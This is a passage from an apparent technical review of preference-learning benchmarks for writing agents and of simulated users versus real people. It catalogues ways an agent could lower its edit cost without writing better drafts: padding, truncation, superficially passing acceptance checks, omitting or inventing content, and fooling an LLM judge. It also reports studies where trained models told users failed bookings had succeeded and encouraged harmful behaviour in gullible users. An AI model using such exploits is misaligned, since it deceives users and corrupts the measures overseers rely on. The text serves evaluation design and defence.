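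No measure of draft quality can correlate very highly with accuracy when most of the agents have the same accuracy. Suppose a draft's score rises by the same amount for each of the four items the agent knows, and accuracy is 1 for every agent except the one that knows nothing. The agent's knowledge then determines the score, but the correlation between accuracy and score over the 16 agents is only 0.52. If the agents that know just one item also had an accuracy of 0, the correlation would be 0.81.

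The correlation of 0.73 has the opposite problem, because the test partly builds it in. The agents receive items word for word from the true profile, and the judge checks the draft for those same items, so an agent with three items will usually score higher than an agent with one. The length of the description in characters correlates with the preference-match score at 0.71, almost as strongly as GPT-4o's similarity rating does. The test shows that the score can measure how many preferences an agent has followed. The test doesn't include the wrong or badly worded descriptions that learning agents often produce.

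### PROSE and the reversed ranking

PLUME accompanies a learning method, PROSE, which describes the user in words, as CIPHER does, but checks the description in two ways. First, the agent writes a draft from its current description, compares it with the user's own text and revises the description to explain the differences, repeating this up to five times. It then splits the descriptions into single preferences, tests each one against the user's earlier texts and discards those with too little support. For example, it discarded "include personal details about characters", which fitted one story but wasn't a general preference.

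Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues compared PROSE with CIPHER and with in-context learning, which puts the user's past texts in the prompt as examples. The scores below are averages over both tasks and four models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The last column shows where each agent falls between the no-learning agent and the oracle.

| Agent | Preference-match score | Position |
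|---|---|---|
| No learning | −1.00 | 0% |
| CIPHER, *k* = 5 | 0.09 | 39% |
| CIPHER, *k* = 1 | 0.14 | 40% |
| CIPHER's approach with PROSE's prompts | 0.74 | 61% |
| PROSE | 1.07 | 73% |
| In-context learning | 1.37 | 84% |
| PROSE and in-context learning combined | 1.49 | 88% |
| Oracle | 1.83 | 100% |

PROSE is 33 percentage points ahead of CIPHER, but 21 of those points come from better prompts. The other 12 come from repeated drafts and checks against earlier texts, which use about six times as many tokens as the simpler approach with the same prompts.

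In Gao and colleagues' original experiments on PRELUDE, CIPHER beat the in-context agents on both tasks, by a wider margin on emails. But on PLUME, in-context learning does far better than CIPHER.

CIPHER also wins on preference-match scores in the 2025 rerun of PRELUDE, so this result does not show that edit distance had been rewarding the wrong method. On summaries, CIPHER with *k* = 1 scored 0.74, while in-context learning scored −0.71, barely above the no-learning agent's −0.74. The two benchmarks would therefore rank these methods differently even if both used PLUME's score.

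A more likely reason is that the agents learn from different material. In PRELUDE, the examples in the prompt are drafts and their revisions, and the agent has to work out what the changes have in common. PLUME's examples are finished texts in exactly the style the user wants, so the agent can copy them. CIPHER was designed to infer why a user changed a draft, and Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had to adapt it to learn from writing samples. Its poor result on PLUME is therefore weak evidence of how well it learns from edits.

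The new profiles also favour copying. In-context learning did best on profiles with a strong structure, such as the style of a tweet. PROSE tended to describe these profiles through details like hashtags and emojis, and it did better when the profile depended on tone, as in "be sharply critical".

The ranking also depends on the model. In-context learning scored between 1.32 and 1.42 with all four models, while PROSE rose from 0.67 with the smallest Qwen model to 1.35 with GPT-4o. PROSE scored higher than in-context learning only with GPT-4o, and the 0.03-point difference is too small to count as a real lead. Current models are much stronger, and if the trend continued, describing the user in words might now be the better method on PLUME.

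### Two measures on the same drafts

In the rerun of PRELUDE, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues applied both edit distance and the preference-match score to the same agents, so the two measures can be compared directly.

| Agent | Summaries, edits per draft | Summaries, match score | Emails, edits per draft | Emails, match score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.1 | 1.62 | 1.0 | 1.57 |
| PROSE | 9.3 | 1.18 | 14.1 | 1.10 |
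| CIPHER, *k* = 5 | 33.9 | 0.82 | 13.3 | 1.09 |
| CIPHER, *k* = 1 | 48.0 | 0.74 | 12.1 | 1.04 |
| In-context learning | 104.2 | −0.71 | 53.4 | 0.87 |
| No learning | 107.8 | −0.74 | 48.1 | 0.86 |

On summaries, edit distance and the judge ranked all six agents in the same order, despite the weak correlation in the subset test.

On emails, CIPHER with *k* = 1 needed the fewest edits of the learning agents, but PROSE had the highest preference-match score. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the weakness of edit distance. However, both differences are too small to distinguish the two agents. PROSE needed two more edits per email, with standard errors of 15 for CIPHER and 6 for PROSE, and scored 0.06 points higher, with standard errors of 0.12 for CIPHER and 0.06 for PROSE.

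*PREDICT* reported the same reversal a year earlier between CIPHER and its own method, a forerunner of PROSE. CIPHER needed fewer edits (13.6 versus 18.9) but scored lower (0.94 versus 0.96). These differences are also well within the variation between runs.

The email results support the critique more strongly. CIPHER with *k* = 1 closed 77% of the gap between the no-learning agent and the oracle by edit distance, but only 25% by preference-match score. The acceptance check probably explains the difference, since an accepted email has an edit cost of zero even if it follows the profile only a little better than before. On summaries, where the profiles are harder to satisfy by default, CIPHER with *k* = 5 closed 69% of the gap by one measure and 66% by the other.

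The accuracy measure fares worse than either. On emails, the no-learning agent scored 25%, while CIPHER with *k* = 1 scored 3% and PROSE 1%, even though both learning agents wrote much better emails. The no-learning agent has no preference description, and presumably scores 25% because an empty text is always closest to the same one of the four profiles, which is the right one a quarter of the time.

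### What the preference-match score leaves out

GPT-4o plays the simulated user in PLUME, scores the drafts and rates the descriptions. If it has an unusual bias about how a podcast should sound, that bias will affect all three roles, and an agent that shares it can do well. The simulated user and the agent also have the same writing prompt, so when the agent is GPT-4o and is given the profile, the two are identical.

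There is little sign that the judge favours GPT-4o's own writing. With the true profile, the smallest Qwen model, which has 7 billion parameters, scored 1.85 on average and GPT-4o scored 1.83. But the Qwen model presumably doesn't write as well as GPT-4o, so the result also suggests that writing quality hardly affects the score once the requested features are present.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, ran into this limitation when they used PLUME to test a different way of controlling style, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes. This can make the text repetitive or incoherent. Because the preference-match score covers only the items in the profile, they had another judge score coherence from 0 to 100, and counted anything below 75 as at least somewhat incoherent. When they combined two styles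 in one of their models, three of the five methods scored below 50.

Subbiah and colleagues say the preference-match score correlates well with human judgements. The 2025 PLUME paper reports how often 16 people preferred one method's texts to another's, but no such correlation.

The score also can't show how much work a draft would leave for the user, since it weights every item equally. Suppose one news summary follows everything in the profile except the ampersands, and another follows everything except the style of a children's book. If the judge finds that each summary clearly contradicts the item it misses, both score 1. The user could fix the first by replacing each "and" with "&", but might have to rewrite all of the second.

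## How an agent could lower the cost without writing better drafts

An agent can lower its edit cost by writing drafts that better fit the hidden profile, but also by exploiting a weakness in the cost formula or the simulated user. So far, few agents have had much opportunity to find such exploits. Gao and colleagues' agents infer preferences from past edits and don't search for drafts with a low edit cost. In Misra and colleagues' experiments, the SFT and DPO objectives don't include edit distance, and the bandit uses the cost only to choose among three finished models.

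Reinforcement learning would optimise the cost much more strongly. An agent trained to write drafts with a low predicted cost would tend to find texts whose cost the prediction model underestimates. Misra and colleagues analysed this kind of training but did not run it. To prevent the problem, their method uses the highest prediction among all the cost models that fit the past edits about equally well. This guards against errors in the prediction, but not against drafts that really do have a low cost without being better. Researchers can also accidentally select for exploits when they keep whichever prompt or method gives the lowest cost.

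| Way to lower the cost | Evidence | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Writing too little or too much | Follows from the formula | Length limits, reporting both raw and normalised costs |
| Passing the acceptance check with superficial signs of the profile | Drafts that fit only partly do seem to pass | A separate quality score, human checks |
| Leaving out or inventing content | Plausible here, observed in related training | A factual check |
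| Leading the user to keep the agent's choices | One worked example | A user who writes separately |
| Adapting to one user model | Observed in related training | Several user models |
| Learning the published profiles | Possible by design | Unpublished profiles |

### Short drafts and padding

If an agent submits an empty draft, the user has to insert every token of the revision, so the edit distance equals the revision's length. A serious attempt can have a higher edit distance. For example, if the agent writes 200 tokens, the revision has 90, and the two texts share only 20 tokens in the same order, the user has to delete or replace the other 180 tokens of the draft. The edit distance is then at least 180, compared with 90 for an empty draft.

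If the draft has *m* tokens and the user can keep at most *k* of them, the edit distance is at least *m* − *k*. An empty draft has a lower cost whenever *m* − *k* is greater than the revision's length. But a draft that is no longer than the revision never has a higher cost than an empty one, because the distance is at most the length of the longer text. Under the raw cost, an agent that doesn't know what the user wants therefore has a reason to keep its drafts short, but not necessarily to leave them empty.

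Dividing by length changes which drafts look good. In each row below, the revision has 90 tokens.

| Draft | Edit distance | Divided by draft | Divided by longer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 90 | undefined | 1 |
| 200 tokens, 20 of them shared | at least 180 | at least 0.9 | at least 0.9 |
| 90 correct tokens and 310 of padding | 310 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| 90 wrong tokens | 90 | 1 | 1 |

A draft of 90 wrong tokens has a much lower raw cost than one with 90 correct tokens and a lot of padding, but the padded draft has the lower cost under either normalisation.

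An agent can lower its normalised cost by adding padding that the user keeps. If a user makes 20 edits to a 100-token email, the normalised cost is 0.2. Adding 100 tokens of pleasantries that the user leaves alone reduces it to 0.1, although the user does just as much editing. Padding doesn't help most drafts if the user deletes it. If a draft of *m* tokens needs *d* edits, adding *p* tokens that the user deletes changes the normalised cost from *d*/*m* to (*d* + *p*)/(*m* + *p*), which is higher unless the cost was already 1 or more.

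These calculations treat the revision as fixed, but in PRELUDE it depends on the draft. The simulated user, GPT-4, edits without seeing the article, so if the draft is empty it might invent a summary or ask for the missing text. A one-sentence draft would be a more practical exploit, because the user could change its style but couldn't restore what the agent had left out. Turning a 20-token sentence into a 30-token one costs at most 30, while summaries from the best CIPHER variant cost 165 on average. Misra and colleagues describe a user who has the context when editing, which should make this exploit harder.

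PRELUDE's results don't clearly show that agents lowered their edit cost by writing less. On summaries, the oracle agent wrote about 265 tokens per draft and the no-learning agent about 220, so knowing the profile made the drafts longer. On emails, the no-learning agent wrote about 400 tokens per draft, while CIPHER-5-MPNET wrote at most 320, even counting the preferences it inferred. Shorter emails may explain part of its lower cost. But CIPHER-5-BERT, which had the lowest edit cost on emails, generated more text than CIPHER-5-MPNET.

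A limit on draft length would rule out the extreme cases, but a single limit won't suit both a tweet and a children's story, and a separate limit for each source would reveal part of the profile. Limits can also lead to other exploits. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to write conversation, with a small language model judging the results. The models raised their scores by writing very long replies, and other exploits appeared after a reward based on length was added. An easier precaution is to report raw cost, normalised cost and average draft length together, since an agent that exploits one of the costs will often do badly on the other.

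Misra and colleagues' theory includes another defence, a penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose the original model submits an empty draft once in a million times. An agent that always submits one incurs a penalty of β log(1,000,000), or about 13.8β. When β is 10, this equals about 138 edits, more than the empty draft saves in the example above. But a large β also discourages useful changes. The benchmark's reported edit cost doesn't include the penalty.

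### Text that repeats until the limit

In the clearest case of degenerate behaviour on record, Misra and colleagues found that models trained with DPO, alone or combined with SFT, tended to repeat text until they reached the 1,000-token limit. Trying different training settings did not solve the problem, so before scoring, Misra and colleagues cut off a draft once it began repeating 200 consecutive characters. They applied the same rule to every method for fairness.

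This was probably a failure of training and not an exploit, because DPO isn't given the edit cost. But a draft that repeats itself can still have a lower normalised cost than the untrained model's summaries, which averaged about 0.95. If a model writes a perfect 150-token summary and repeats it until the draft has 1,000 tokens, the user deletes the last 850, for a normalised cost of 0.85.

If trimming removed all the repeated text, the cost of this draft would fall from 0.85 to zero. The published costs are therefore those of the trained models combined with a filter. That is reasonable for a practical assistant, which could use the same filter, but it makes the costs less informative about what the models learned. The rule also wouldn't catch a model that repeats itself in different words. Misra and colleagues suggest a length penalty or a more stable training method as alternatives.

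### Passing the acceptance check

An accepted draft has zero edit cost, so a small increase in how often the user accepts drafts can lower the average cost as much as a large improvement in the rejected ones. Suppose the user rejects 80% of an agent's drafts and makes 240 edits to each, an average of 192 edits per round. The agent can reduce this average to 168 either by writing drafts that need 30 fewer edits when rejected or by getting the user to accept one more draft in every ten.

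The easiest way to pass may be to include the most visible items in the profile. For research abstracts, PRELUDE's profile is "tweet style, simple English, inquisitive, skillful foreshadowing, with emojis". An agent might add emojis, a hashtag and an opening question to an ordinary summary and ignore the foreshadowing. This could pass because GPT-4 evaluates the style as a whole and isn't required to check each item.

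No one has shown an agent deliberately lowering its edit cost without writing better drafts. But in the rerun by Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, CIPHER's emails received few edits despite modest preference-match scores, which suggests that drafts can pass when they only partly fit the user's preferences. CIPHER can also lower its cost this way unintentionally, because it reuses preference descriptions that happened to produce passing drafts.

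Reporting the preference-match score beside the edit cost would reveal many such drafts, because the judge checks every item separately. PRELUDE's five summary profiles contain 22 items, so scoring a run of 200 summaries would take 880 judgements. But the judge can be exploited too. The models in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* also learned to repeat recent turns word for word, reaffirm details unnecessarily and put several possible replies in parentheses. A writing agent that was unsure of the format might likewise include both bullet points and questions, and the judge would mark either one as present.

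These tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers did not use in training because of its cost and usage limits. This suggests training an agent with one judge and testing it with a stronger one. The stronger judge is affordable for the final test, which needs far fewer judgements than training, but it stops being independent if researchers repeatedly adjust their agent to suit it.

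People can also check a sample of drafts. Gao and colleagues gave three people 20 summaries, some by CIPHER and some by the oracle agent, and asked them to edit any that didn't fit a stated preference. On average, each person made 211 token edits to CIPHER's summaries and left 60% of them unedited, compared with 98 token edits and 77% unedited for the oracle's. In a separate comparison of 15 pairs, seven people preferred CIPHER's summaries to the best in-context agent's 73% of the time, by majority vote. Both results make it less likely that CIPHER's advantage comes only from a quirk of the GPT-4 user.

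Checks with human participants are small because people's time is expensive, and they can miss the same problems as the benchmark. Gao and colleagues told participants to leave a text alone if it matched the specified style, so someone following that instruction would have no reason to correct a false statement. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' test had 16 participants and covered only two profiles for each task. Participants preferred PROSE combined with in-context learning to CIPHER 92% of the time and to in-context learning alone 69% of the time.

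### False or missing content

Because PRELUDE's user judges only style, an agent can omit or invent content at little risk, and doing so would sometimes lower its edit cost. For news articles, the user prefers playful, positive language, but the article might be about a robbery in which someone was hurt. A draft that leaves out the injury would fit that preference better than an accurate one. The preference-match score wouldn't reveal the omission either.

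No published experiment has shown an agent learning to do this to lower its edit cost. The closest evidence is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on positive and negative feedback from simulated users. In one test, the user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the trip was a good idea, or to carry on as if nothing had gone wrong.

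Neither the booking user nor PRELUDE's user can see everything needed to judge the answer. But the booking model had a stronger incentive to deceive, because telling the truth led to worse feedback. In PRELUDE, an accurate draft in the right style would usually pass too.

Williams and colleagues also tested whether a model would exploit a small minority of users. Simulated users asked a therapist-like chatbot about problems such as drug use, and only 2% of them rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from hints that they were gullible or dependent, and encouraged their harmful behaviour while giving the others appropriate advice. In a writing benchmark, an average over all rounds could hide an exploit that works with only one profile. Reporting the cost for each profile would help reveal it, although in PRELUDE each average would then cover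 only 40 or 50 drafts per run.

The experiments by Williams and colleagues show that a model can learn through training to exploit a weakness in its users. Their model began with safety training and its behaviour was almost entirely acceptable, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of further training. The experiments don't show how common such weaknesses are, because the researchers designed the users to reward bad behaviour.

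A writing benchmark could have another model check each draft against its source for omissions and unsupported claims. That model would have to read every source document and would make mistakes of its own. Researchers would also have to decide how many edits to count for each false statement, or report accuracy separately.

Using such a judge during training is riskier than using it only in the final test. Williams and colleagues had language models filter problematic conversations out of the training data. This helped in some cases, but in others the trained model learned subtler manipulation. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to remove the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's results on standard safety tests.

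### Leading the user to keep the agent's choices

An editing user may keep parts of a draft that they would never have written, such as the questions in the hot-dog summary. An agent could exploit this by making its choices hard to remove. If every paragraph depends on a question-and-answer format, changing the format means rewriting the whole text, and a user whose profile doesn't mention the format has little reason to do so.

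No writing agent is known to have learned this strategy. In another test by Williams and colleagues, however, a chatbot did learn to influence what users did before they gave feedback. The users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues call the setup unrealistic, but it shows how a model can improve its ratings by changing users' behaviour instead of giving better advice.

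PLUME's user writes separately, which prevents this kind of influence but provides no direct evidence of what a user would change in a draft. A compromise would be to have the user edit drafts in most rounds and write from scratch in a few. If its revisions regularly contained features absent from both its profile and the texts it wrote from scratch, the agent's drafts were probably influencing its revisions.

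### Adapting to one user model

When one model plays both the agent and the user, as GPT-4 does in PRELUDE, the user may make fewer edits because the agent's ordinary phrasing is close to its own, regardless of how well the draft fits the profile. This may be why, in Misra and colleagues' study, the Llama user edited the Llama agents' drafts less than the Qwen user did.

Training can make an agent depend even more on one user model. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which presents a system for generating practice tasks for customer-service agents, includes an experiment in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen agent learned from conversations with a user played by DeepSeek-V3.2. The user's replies were very predictable in one version (temperature 0.1) and more varied in the other (temperature 1.0).

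The agent trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards during training than the agent trained with the varied user. The first agent's score on retail tasks stayed high throughout when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user, but with GPT-4.1 as the user, it peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The second agent's scores with GPT-4.1 remained stable or improved, and it eventually overtook the first.

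*LOGIGEN* attributes the scores to the agent learning to phrase questions in ways that drew hints or favourable replies from the predictable user, but ordinary overfitting to that user's way of speaking could also produce them. In either case, the agent came to depend on the user in the task even though success was measured exactly, by a program that checked whether the database was left in the correct state. This is relevant to edit cost because edit distance is also exact but depends on a revision written by one particular model.

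In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether gains from training with simulated users carry over to people. They trained copies of a small Qwen assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. The assistant trained with a language model that was only told to act as a user earned higher rewards in training, but people preferred it to the original assistant just 51% of the time, no better than chance. That figure was 58% when the simulated user had been fine-tuned on messages from real users.

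The assistants trained with role-playing users also did much worse with the fine-tuned user, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user did well with both kinds. Suh and colleagues therefore propose testing each assistant with simulated users it was not trained with, as a cheap substitute for testing with people.

Testing with several simulated users multiplies the cost of evaluation, and the users may still share faults. In an automated test on real users' requests, Suh and colleagues found that giving role-playing models varied personalities helped, but using larger models did not. Fine-tuning models on real users' behaviour worked better, and larger models improved the results further. Fine-tuning a simulated editor in the same way would require a large collection of people's actual edits, which companies seldom release.

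### Learning the published profiles

PRELUDE has only nine profiles, and Gao and colleagues published all of them. An agent that recognised the source of each document could look up the right profile and behave like the oracle agent from the first round. The oracle's cumulative cost is about a fifth of the best CIPHER variant's on both tasks, so this lookup would easily beat an agent that has to learn from edits. It would not help users whose preferences weren't among the nine profiles.

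Misra and colleagues train their agents on thousands of edits made according to the same profiles that the test uses. This suits their goal of adapting a model to a known user or group, but a low edit-distance cost doesn't show that the model can work out unfamiliar preferences.

A model could also have learned the profiles before the experiment began. The paper and its code have been online since 2024, so they may be in the training data of newer models. It is unknown whether any model uses the profiles this way. Researchers could look for signs by asking a model to list PRELUDE's preferences, or by comparing its first drafts on the published profiles with those on new profiles of similar difficulty.

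Keeping some profiles private would be a stronger safeguard, but other researchers could not inspect them for vague or overlapping items, as Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues did with PRELUDE's, and somebody would have to run the tests for everyone. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues instead encourage others to use PLUME with new sets of preferences, although results on different sets are hard to compare. A benchmark could also draw its profiles at random from a public list of items. Choosing four items from a list of 20 gives 4,845 possible profiles, too many to cover with a handful of fixed styles, but an agent could still learn the 20 items and would never have to recognise a preference outside the list.

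## Whether simulated users edit as people do

How closely a simulated user has to resemble a person depends on what the benchmark is for. The strictest standard is that it makes the same edits a person would, which matters if the agent is supposed to learn from them. A looser standard is that its average edit distance matches a person's, so if it changes 165 tokens per draft, a person would also change about 165. The loosest is that its edits rank agents in the same order as people's edits would, even if every distance is wrong, for example because it always changes exactly eight times as many tokens as a person.

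When agents learn from edits, however, the ranking depends on what the edits look like. If a simulated user's edits are clearer or more consistent than people's, only the learning agents benefit.

### What people changed in PRELUDE's summaries

The three people who edited summaries for Gao and colleagues didn't know which came from CIPHER and which from the oracle agent. The paper doesn't say how many of the 20 summaries each agent supplied, but the reported shares of unedited summaries fit only an even split of ten each. The average totals of 211 and 98 token edits per person then give these costs per summary:

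| Agent | Three people | GPT-4 user |
|---|---|---|
| CIPHER-5-MPNET | 21 | 165 |
| Oracle | 10 | 33 |

The GPT-4 user made about eight times as many edits as people did to CIPHER's summaries and about three times as many to the oracle's, so no single factor would convert its edit distances into human ones. It also exaggerated the gap between the agents, editing CIPHER's summaries five times as much as the oracle's, whereas people edited them about twice as much.

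People made smaller edits than GPT-4, regardless of how often each edited. The three people edited 40% of CIPHER's summaries and changed about 53 tokens in each one they edited. GPT-4 changed an average of 165 tokens per summary, including the summaries it accepted unchanged. Its average for the summaries it edited must therefore be at least 165, or at least three times the average for people.

These are rough comparisons, because the people and GPT-4 edited different summaries. GPT-4's average covers all 200 rounds, including the early ones, before CIPHER had learned much. If the people received summaries from later rounds, they had less to correct. That can't explain the difference for the oracle, which doesn't learn. But GPT-4 rejected so few of the oracle's summaries that its average for a sample of ten could easily have been far from 33. The participants also came from the researchers'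 personal network. People left CIPHER's summaries unedited in 18 of 30 cases and the oracle's in 23 of 30, a difference that could be due to chance.

There is slightly better evidence that the simulated user ranks agents as people do. Seven people compared summaries from the last 50 rounds, and their judgements put three agents in the same order as the GPT-4 user's edit costs did, with the oracle first, CIPHER second and the best in-context agent third. CIPHER beat the in-context agent in 11 of 15 pairs by majority vote. If the two were equally good, a result at least that favourable to CIPHER would occur about 6% of the time. CIPHER lost most of its comparisons with the oracle, but its reported win rate of 23.7% is impossible with 15 pairs, since three wins would be 20% and four would be 26.7%.

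The 16 people who compared texts for Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues agreed with PLUME's LLM judge about which methods were better. But they only chose between finished texts, so the test doesn't show how much they would have edited or whether GPT-4o writes as they would.

### Thirty people and a GPT-4o user

The most direct comparison of human and simulated editors is *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, by Felix Gröner and Erin Chiou of Arizona State University. They ran their simplified version of PRELUDE with GPT-4o as the user, then gave nearly the same task to people.

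Each person received ten GPT-4o summaries of Wikipedia articles, on subjects such as the composer Hans Zimmer and the Apple Vision Pro headset. They could edit each summary in a text box to suit an assigned audience, either young children watching an educational TV show or busy managers. Each of three groups worked with a different agent from the simulation: one that did not learn, one that used recent edits as examples (in-context learning), and one that kept a list of inferred preferences.

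The human and simulated tasks differed in a few ways. People could read the original article, while the GPT-4o user edited without it. People worked through ten summaries, and the simulated user worked through 20. People writing for children had to include an open question, which the simulation required only for high-school students.

Gröner and Chiou recruited 76 people, of whom 60 came from the research platform Prolific and 16 were students. Of the 64 who finished, they excluded 18 who had taken less than five minutes, too little time to read everything, and 16 who had not changed the first summary. That left 30 people, with nine in the no-learning group, 13 in the in-context group and eight in the group whose agent kept a list.

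For the children's audience, they compared the style of the finished revisions:

| | GPT-4o user | People |
|---|---|---|
| Number of revisions | 180 | 130 |
| Average length in tokens | 157 | 88 |
| Different words as a share of all words | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Flesch reading ease (higher is easier) | 76.8 | 63.6 |

All three differences in style are statistically significant. For managers, the differences were much smaller, though the simulated revisions were still significantly longer.

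The length of a revision sets only a minimum for its edit distance. Cutting a 160-token draft to 88 tokens takes at least 72 deletions, while a revision of 157 tokens might need only a few changes. The difference in vocabulary may be partly due to length, because common words recur more often in a longer text. The difference in reading ease is more informative. The instructions asked for words that were not too advanced, and GPT-4o followed them more thoroughly than people did.

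Two people revising for the same audience took different approaches. One cut a summary about Google's NotebookLM from 82 words to 35. The result still called the product "AI-driven", contained a grammatical error and had no open question. The other expanded a summary about an emoji-only chat app from 83 words to 108, rewriting it as a chatty story and adding 13 emojis. GPT-4o's revisions were more consistent than people's and more extreme in style.

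The NotebookLM edit also shows why human edits are harder to learn from. The agent inferred 11 preferences from this one revision, including a factual tone and a lack of imagery. Those are poor guidelines for an exciting children's programme. The person may have just deleted details without bothering to make the rest more fun, and the agent couldn't tell whether the edit reflected a preference or a lack of effort.

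In the simulation, learning helped after a single edit. Gröner and Chiou tested with people whether drafts were more similar to their revisions in the last round than in the first. They measured similarity with BERTScore, which closely tracked normalised edit distance in this experiment. Drafts improved significantly for the group whose agent kept a list of preferences (p = .003), but not for the no-learning or in-context groups.

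Gröner and Chiou don't trust that improvement. Everyone in the group seemed to edit mainly by cutting sentences, with little or no rephrasing. An additional step also made the agent slower to load, which may have driven away more committed participants and tired those who stayed. Gröner and Chiou conclude that learning brought people no benefit, which contradicts their simulation.

### Small groups and missing editors

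That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. With 13 people, a test like theirs has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the improvement is at least about 0.7 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from in-context learning. The two experiments also tested for learning differently: the simulation mainly compared the learning agent with the no-learning agent at the same point, while the human experiment mainly compared each group's last round with its own first round.

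The exclusions are a larger problem for anyone interested in edit cost. Gröner and Chiou assumed that the first summary always needed editing, so they excluded people who left it unchanged as not taking the task seriously. This removed 16 of the 46 people (35%) who had spent at least five minutes. In a benchmark, their first summaries would have had an edit cost of zero. Some of these people may have been careless and others satisfied, but removing them all makes the remaining people look more like a user who edits eagerly.

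Gröner and Chiou repeated the analysis with these 16 people included. Average similarity rose because so many summaries were unedited, but the pattern was the same, with significant improvement only for the agent that kept a list. (The reported p value of .002 doesn't match its test statistic, which gives about .02.)

The participants also differed from ordinary users. They wrote for an assigned audience, had no use for the result, and were told not to spend too long on each summary. Someone about to email a client would probably edit more carefully. Gröner and Chiou also didn't monitor how people worked, so some participants could have used a chatbot. General tiredness is a less likely explanation for the light editing, since the no-learning group edited as much towards the end as at the beginning.

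The same model, GPT-4o, wrote the drafts, edited them as the simulated user and inferred the preferences. It could have learned quickly because the simulated edits were consistent or because it was familiar with its own style. Using a different model as the simulated user would help separate these explanations. Models newer than this 2024 version of GPT-4o may also edit differently.

The two experiments did agree on one point, that GPT-4o's default summaries needed less editing for managers than for children, although this is only apparent for the simulated user. A simulation may therefore be good enough to show where an assistant's default style fits badly, even if it exaggerates how quickly an agent can learn to fix the problem. Gröner and Chiou used theirs similarly, to choose the conditions for the human experiment.

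### People and simulated users in conversation

Larger studies have compared simulated users with real people in conversations with an assistant. None measures edits, but they test the same basic method of telling a language model to act as a person.

The document-writing part of SimulatorArena, for which Dou and colleagues collected 459 conversations, comes closest to editing. People chose a topic for an email, blog post or piece of creative writing, answered at least six questions about what they wanted, and then directed an assistant. They described the changes they wanted, and a separate model updated the document.

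People's messages averaged 33 words. A simulated user with only basic instructions averaged 78, and one that reasoned before writing averaged 124. Giving the reasoning user a target length reduced its average to 31 words but lengthened its conversations from about nine turns to 12, compared with seven for people. Controlling length alone also did little to bring the simulated ratings of assistants closer to human ones. A simulated editor could likewise match people's average edit distance without making the same changes.

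Detailed profiles worked better, but Dou and colleagues extracted each one from the real conversation they were trying to reproduce. PRELUDE's designers had no such conversations, so they had to invent their profiles. Ranking the assistants may also have been fairly easy, because people gave similar ratings to all but two weak ones. Simulated and human ratings might agree less among assistants of similar quality.

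*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent changes flight bookings or handles shopping orders. Both groups played the customer and dealt with the same agent.

They scored each simulated user from 0 to 100 by averaging six measures. Four cover behaviour: communication style, information sharing, requests for clarification and reactions to errors. The other two compare how often the agent succeeds and how the user rates it. The best simulated user, which used DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another in the same way.

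Style accounted for much of the gap. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 45.1 on it, compared with 87.4 for people. When GPT-4o played the user, 49% of messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% for people. Simulated users also volunteered more information and complained less. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models as the user, reaching up to 77.8%.

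Cooperative simulated customers made the agent look better, but the GPT-4 editor in PRELUDE made agents look worse by rewriting so much. Both behaviours are plausible in a model trained to be helpful, since it may volunteer the order number when playing a customer and rewrite thoroughly when playing an editor. The direction of the error therefore depends on the task, so researchers can't correct edit costs with an adjustment from customer service.

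*Lost in Simulation*, also based on τ-bench, found larger errors at individual success levels than in the overall average. The researchers ran each shopping task five times with a GPT-4o user, then chose three tasks at each of six success rates from 0% to 100%. This made the simulated average about 50%, about 5 points above the 45.2% that the same agent achieved with people in the United States. But the agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated rate of 60%. The weighted average gap across all six levels was 15.1 percentage points.

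Some of that gap is probably chance. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will still fail all five runs about a third of the time, and then appear to do better when people attempt the task. Even five more runs with the same simulated user would have shown some gap. This doesn't explain the differences between groups of people, because everyone drew from the same 18 tasks. The average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

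Benchmarks with a simulated editor could have the same weakness. PRELUDE's profiles specify tone and format but not the user's dialect, age or first language, so the edits reflect whatever kind of writer GPT-4 simulates by default. An agent could have a low edit cost with that writer and still need a lot of correction from someone who writes differently.

Results also depend on which model simulates the user. The same agent's success rate across all the shopping tasks ranged from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Misra and colleagues saw a comparable effect on edit cost when they replaced their Qwen user with a Llama one.

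### Simulated users that still act like assistants

Many researchers trace these differences to training, which teaches a language model to be cooperative and thorough. An instruction to play a user may not override those habits. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for this bias in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

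They had Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, reflect on the same conversations from the user's point of view and then from the assistant's. They subtracted the average activations for the assistant's reflections from those for the user's to get a direction that represents the user's role. Adding this direction to the activations while the model wrote, a technique called steering, could push the model towards behaving like a user.

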